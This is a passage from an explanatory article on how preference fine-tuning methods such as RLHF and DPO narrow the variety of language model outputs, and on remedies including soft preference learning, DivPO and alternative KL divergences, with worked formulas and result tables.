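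They tested whether writing out reasoning makes the final answers more alike by stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered. They report that this recovered no variety and conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights. Their figures support this on most tasks but not on summaries. For the final Think model, semantic distance on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, rose from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, winning 12.5% of comparisons instead of 38.2%, so much of the added variety may have come from errors.

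### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, because there are many ways to be wrong. To check whether the correct answers also become less varied, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured semantic distance first among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If the second figure falls as much as the first, the model has lost variety among its correct answers.

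The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MBPP and HumanEval contain programming problems. The last column shows the fall in variety among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

| Test | Base: all / correct | Instruct: all / correct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 91% |
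| GSM8K | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | 10% |

On IFEval, nearly all of the loss of variety was a real narrowing of the model's answers, while on HumanEval nearly all of it came from discarding wrong programs. The paper's text gives 38% for MBPP, but that seems to be the share of the loss that disappears when only correct answers are counted.

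The split is approximate because the second measurement includes only prompts that the model answered correctly at least twice, so the two models may be compared on different prompts. This matters most on HumanEval, where the base model solves 1.6% of problems on the first attempt.

Repeated sampling becomes less useful when a model's correct answers become less varied. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's by only 0.4 points. Most of that difference arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that were both right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. Taking the most common answer added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 points for the Think model without reasoning, whose correct answers were only about half as varied.

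High variety does not by itself make a model's stories better. On the story prompts, the RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety, but their stories were no better than the base model's. The final Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the variety but won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model.

### A preference for the familiar

Annotators may cause some of the narrowing if they favour text that sounds familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a finding by a different Zhang and colleagues (2025) that annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that predicted the annotators' choices perfectly would reproduce this preference, which is called typicality bias.

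A short calculation shows how a slight bias can narrow the output. Suppose that the reward for a response is its quality $q$ plus a small bonus for familiarity, $\gamma \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The optimal model is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \gamma/\beta}\; e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, an answer that the reference model considers ten times more probable than another wins 56% of votes when the two are equally good. At β = 0.1, the exponent on the reference probabilities is 2, and at β = 0.01 it is 11. Take five equally good openings for a story:

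| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| After DPO, β = 0.1 | 56% | 32% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| After DPO, β = 0.01 | 96% | 4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The openings are equally good, but with the smaller β the model almost always uses the most familiar one. The calculation is a simplification. The probabilities of two long responses can differ by a factor of a billion, and the formula would then predict that the more familiar response wins 89% of votes. Real annotators probably don't favour familiar responses that strongly.

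### Models that vary too much

Fine-tuning can also leave a model with too much variety. Skobelev and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the direction of the error depends on the model and the data. They measure variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2$$

The ratio $R$ is the model's collision probability $C$ divided by that of the people it should resemble. If people split 50–50 on a question, their $C$ is 0.5. A model that answers 80–20 has a $C$ of 0.68, so $R$ is 1.36 and the model varies too little. If the people split 80–20 and the model 50–50, $R$ is 0.74 and the model varies too much.

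The researchers tested four small open models on three social surveys and on a collection of human solutions to programming problems. They compared programs by similarity of structure instead of exact matches. On the surveys, three of the four models started with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, meaning their answers varied much less than people's. On the programs, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than human programmers and others less.

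SFT on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues explain this with a bound. If $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

SFT reduces the KL divergence between the distribution of human answers and the model's distribution, so a model that imitates the human answers closely enough must also match their variety. With too few examples, the model's answers can be either more or less varied than the human ones.

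None of these experiments used DPO, and the reassuring result doesn't carry over to it. SFT trains the model to match the distribution of the example answers. DPO with a small β trains it towards a sharper distribution than the votes imply, so more preference data would bring the model closer to the wrong distribution. The study still gives developers a reason to compare a model with a human reference before they try to increase its variety.

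### Separate control of variety and closeness

The KL penalty in RLHF does two jobs at once. It equals the cross-entropy between the trained model and the reference, which is low when the trained model writes text that the reference considers probable, minus the trained model's entropy, which is high when its answers vary. Slocum and colleagues gave each part its own weight, in a method they call soft preference learning (SPL):

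$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy and $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ the cross-entropy. Following the steps of the DPO derivation gives a loss on preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

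When α equals β, this is DPO. For two answers, the optimum is $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y$. At α = 1, $p$ enters the formula unchanged. If β is 0.1, the reference probabilities also count for less than in DPO, and reference odds of a million to one shrink to 4 to 1.

The ratio α/β works like a sampling temperature applied to whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities of each token separately, so at settings above 1 the model occasionally picks a nonsensical token and the rest of the answer may become incoherent. SPL flattens the probabilities of complete answers and keeps their ranking. On Anthropic's dialogues, it gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure (three of each).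 In six of the nine, it beat every sampling method tried, including ones that exclude very unlikely tokens.

Loss of variety hurts a model's performance on problems it can already solve. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, sampled up to 128 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct.

| Problems | Samples | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 |
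|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

SPL helped only on hard problems with many attempts. A user who wants a single answer to an easy problem would lose about 10 points. The gain also depended on α/β. At a ratio of 1.2, the share of hard problems solved in 128 attempts fell to 43.1%, below DPO's share. When the researchers excluded very unlikely tokens during sampling, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard problems from MATH, a more difficult set.

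The settings that worked for mathematics hardly help minority opinions. At β = 0.1 and α/β = 1.1, an opinion with 60% of the votes still makes up 98% of the model's answers. Matching the vote shares would require an α/β ratio of 10, and Slocum and colleagues found that quality declines at high ratios, although the answers stay mostly readable.

### Making rare answers win

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are selected. For each prompt, its method (DivPO) samples a pool of answers and scores them with a reward model. It then takes the rarest of the high-scoring answers as the chosen response and the most common of the low-scoring ones as the rejected response. This deliberately makes rarity a one-sided attribute, in the sense used for length and formatting.

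In DivPO, a setting ρ determines which answers count as high-scoring or low-scoring. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ρ is 30%, the chosen answer must score at least 0.7 and the rejected one at most 0.3. At ρ = 0, DivPO picks the best and worst answers, like ordinary DPO. An answer can count as rare because the model gives it a low probability, because it uses uncommon words, or because another language model classifies it as rare.

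One test asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, giving each a first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Before further training, the model named more than 10% of them Astrid. All correctly formatted answers counted as equally good, and DivPO used word frequency to define rarity. The table shows the share of distinct values among valid answers in 10,000 samples, averaged over the three attributes.

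| Training | Distinct values | Valid format | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DPO on new pairs at each step | 8.5% | nearly 100% | 0.139 |
| DivPO on fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| DivPO on new pairs at each step | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

Generating new pairs during training reduced variety under DPO, probably because the pairs came from an increasingly narrow model. It increased variety under DivPO. New pairs also protect DivPO against overcorrection, because a name that becomes common stops counting as rare and starts to lose, whereas fixed pairs would keep rewarding it.

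Variety increased with almost no loss of quality in this task because the answers differed in quality only by format. Stories show a clearer trade-off. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the model to list five keywords for a title, then had the untrained model write a one-paragraph story from each list. Sixteen stories per title contained on average 708 different words with DPO's keywords, 814 with DivPO at ρ = 30% and 921 at ρ = 50%. The reward model's score fell from 0.1638 to 0.1600 and then to 0.1528. The untrained model's own keywords gave 766 words and a score of 0.1609, so both DivPO settings produced more varied stories than no training did, but with lower scores. At ρ = 50%, an answer barely above the middle of the range can be preferred to one barely below it, and training on such pairs then favours rarity more than quality.

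The evidence comes from short creative tasks scored by a reward model. If reward models share the annotators' typicality bias, they may underrate unusual stories, and more variety could reduce quality less than these scores suggest.

### Other divergences

The penalty in DPO and RLHF is the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. It punishes a model for writing what the reference would not write, but hardly for dropping some of what the reference would write. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which Fisch and colleagues added to the DPO loss, has the opposite emphasis. Using it in place of the reverse version changes the optimal model to

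$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda(x) - r(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential function has gone, so a less popular answer loses probability much more slowly as its reward falls behind. The next table gives the probability of the majority's answer at β = 0.1, when the reference model considers both answers equally probable.

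| Vote share | DPO (reverse KL) | SPL, α = 0.2 | SPL, α = 1 | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 88% | 60% | 89% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 80% | 97% |

Forward KL thus preserves some of the minority answer but still exaggerates the majority. This agrees with a theoretical result that Skobelev and colleagues cite. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that common reward settings can produce concentrated output under either direction of the KL penalty.

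*Beyond Reverse KL*, by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), tested DPO with a range of divergences. According to Lanchantin and colleagues' summary, reverse KL gave the most accurate models and the least variety, while forward KL gave the most variety and lower accuracy. Slocum and colleagues tried divergences ranging from reverse to forward KL, and stopped at forward KL because the model wrote incoherent text beyond it.
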